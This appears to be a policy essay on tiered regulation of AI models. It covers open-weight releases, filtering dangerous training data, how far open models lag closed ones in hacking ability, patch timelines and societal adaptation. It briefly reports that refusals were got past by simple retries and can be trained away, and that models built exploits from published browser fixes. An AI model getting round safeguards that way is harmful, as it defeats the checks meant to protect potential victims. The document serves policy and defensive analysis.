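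The developer can watch code-sharing sites and AI agent leaderboards for new techniques, but it can't foresee everything its customers will build. Another company that builds a product much more capable than the model inside it should test the product and accept a tier for it. Cloud companies could look for unusual bursts of computing, though Goemans and colleagues doubt that heavy monitoring would be legal or commercially workable. Secret assets are even harder for a regulator to test, but few organisations have them.

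One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any tool can achieve. Big Sleep, for instance, used a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the highest level stays the same. Together, these points support regulating mainly the model, as long as its tier lapses when someone finds a much better way to use it. A future model that kept learning after release would need repeated tests even without new tools, because its weights would keep changing.

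### Open weights

A regulator can't usefully change the tier of an open-weight model after release, because anyone who prefers the old version can keep it even if the developer publishes a safer one. Whoever decides whether to publish the weights therefore has to assume that users will face no filters or monitoring and will have trained away the model's refusals. Users may not even need that training, since AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by trying again a few times.

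The regulator also has to allow for tools that don't exist yet. Suppose the limit is a 1% success rate for novices who use the model to attempt some attack, and better tools are likely to triple that rate while the model is in use. Novices should then succeed less than about 0.3% of the time in tests before release. Testers should try to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities by training it on dangerous material, since attackers can do the same.

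Most open-weight models are far below any such limit, and their benefits are large. Users can run them privately, adapt them to unusual work and count on nobody changing or withdrawing them.

Hosting a model near the limit for a period before publishing its weights gives the developer a last chance to correct mistakes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that it gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious problem, but it gives most defenders little time to prepare. A delay of several months would be more useful, and the developer could sell hosted access in the meantime.

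### Removing dangerous material before training

Filtering the training data is one of the few protections that can still work after a model is published. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns what they contain.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered out text that could help with biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, with more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training.

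These results are encouraging for biology, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An attacker with the right papers or a search tool could supply the same information. The experiment also measured knowledge, not success in a laboratory. A model as large as Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may be able to infer some of what the filter removed. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the experiment. A regulator could count filtering as real protection against novices, but should test the finished model with search tools before relying on that protection.

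Filtering is much less promising for cybersecurity. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model doesn't need to have memorised attacks, because it can invent them using its general reasoning and programming skills. Removing those skills would also remove most of the model's commercial value.

Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). It refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The reduction may have had some effect,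 since the original version might have done even better. A developer that wants credit for such a reduction should let outsiders test the model before and after it.

### The lag between closed and open models

Restricting a closed model keeps an ability from the public only until another developer releases the weights of a model with the same ability. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI most recently estimated this lag at six to seven months (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held.

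Estimates for general ability vary more. Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, but they think this probably understates the gap because companies hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for new kinds of work.

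Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

A national regulator has limited control over the lag. Chinese companies made all the open-weight models in these cyber comparisons, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have stopped their release. American developers can still slow imitation by protecting their weights from theft and making it harder to train rival models on their models' answers.

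### What a few months can buy

Restriction is most useful if defenders can use the model during the lag. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or about 30 a month, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Suppose a new model can find 2,000 serious flaws in a program. A well-staffed company with vetted access to the model fixes 400 a month, while a volunteer project fixes 30. Users take a month to install each update, so a fix protects them in time only if it is finished at least a month before an equally capable open-weight model is released.

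| Lag | Flaws left, company | Flaws left, volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 months | 800 | 1,910 |
| 6 months | None | 1,850 |

A six-month restriction gives the company enough time but barely helps the volunteers. Paying for more people to check and install repairs could help them more than another month of restriction.

The month before users install an update is also more dangerous than it used to be, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A victim would still have to visit a malicious website. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Software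 companies should shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Better defences against biological weapons may take longer to build than a rival takes to publish an equal model. Suppose an open-weight model would add 2,000 expected deaths a year until DNA suppliers improved their screening enough to stop the attacks, and that this improvement takes two years. Publishing the model now would add 4,000 expected deaths. Restricting it for the six months before a rival publishes an equal model would prevent 1,000 of them, and finishing the screening improvements a year earlier would prevent another 2,000.

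### Adapting to abilities that have spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restriction becomes less practical as more developers learn to build advanced models, and that it blocks good uses as well as bad ones. They recommend complementing it with adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an ability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can make a harmful use less likely, defend against attempts, and repair the damage afterwards. Against ransomware attacks on a hospital, these measures could include police action against the gangs, faster software updates, and backups that the attackers can't reach.

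Recent experience gives this argument some support. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written in October, Lambert (2026) defended his earlier view that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but by speeding up existing trends. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible change. He also admitted he was nervous about this view after a wave of critical software flaws came to light that month.

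GLM-5.3 may be too weak a test of his claim. Lee and Barry estimate that it is as capable as the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, but Moonshot published its weights only in November, and attackers may need months to make full use of them.

Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points are fair, since Hugging Face has expert staff that most hospitals lack. Adaptation also moves costs from the developer to everyone who has to defend themselves, so a regulator could charge developers a fee to help cover those costs.

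Some harms are much harder to adapt to. In 2020, the first fully tested COVID vaccine was authorised nearly 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and more than a million people died in that time. Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would reduce the toll of an engineered pandemic, but they would not prevent the first deaths. For models that could help start one, a regulator should keep the restrictions even if they give people only a few more months to prepare.

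It should also move such a model to a lighter tier only once defences work. To check DNA screening, for example, it could send suppliers disguised test orders and count how many they catch.
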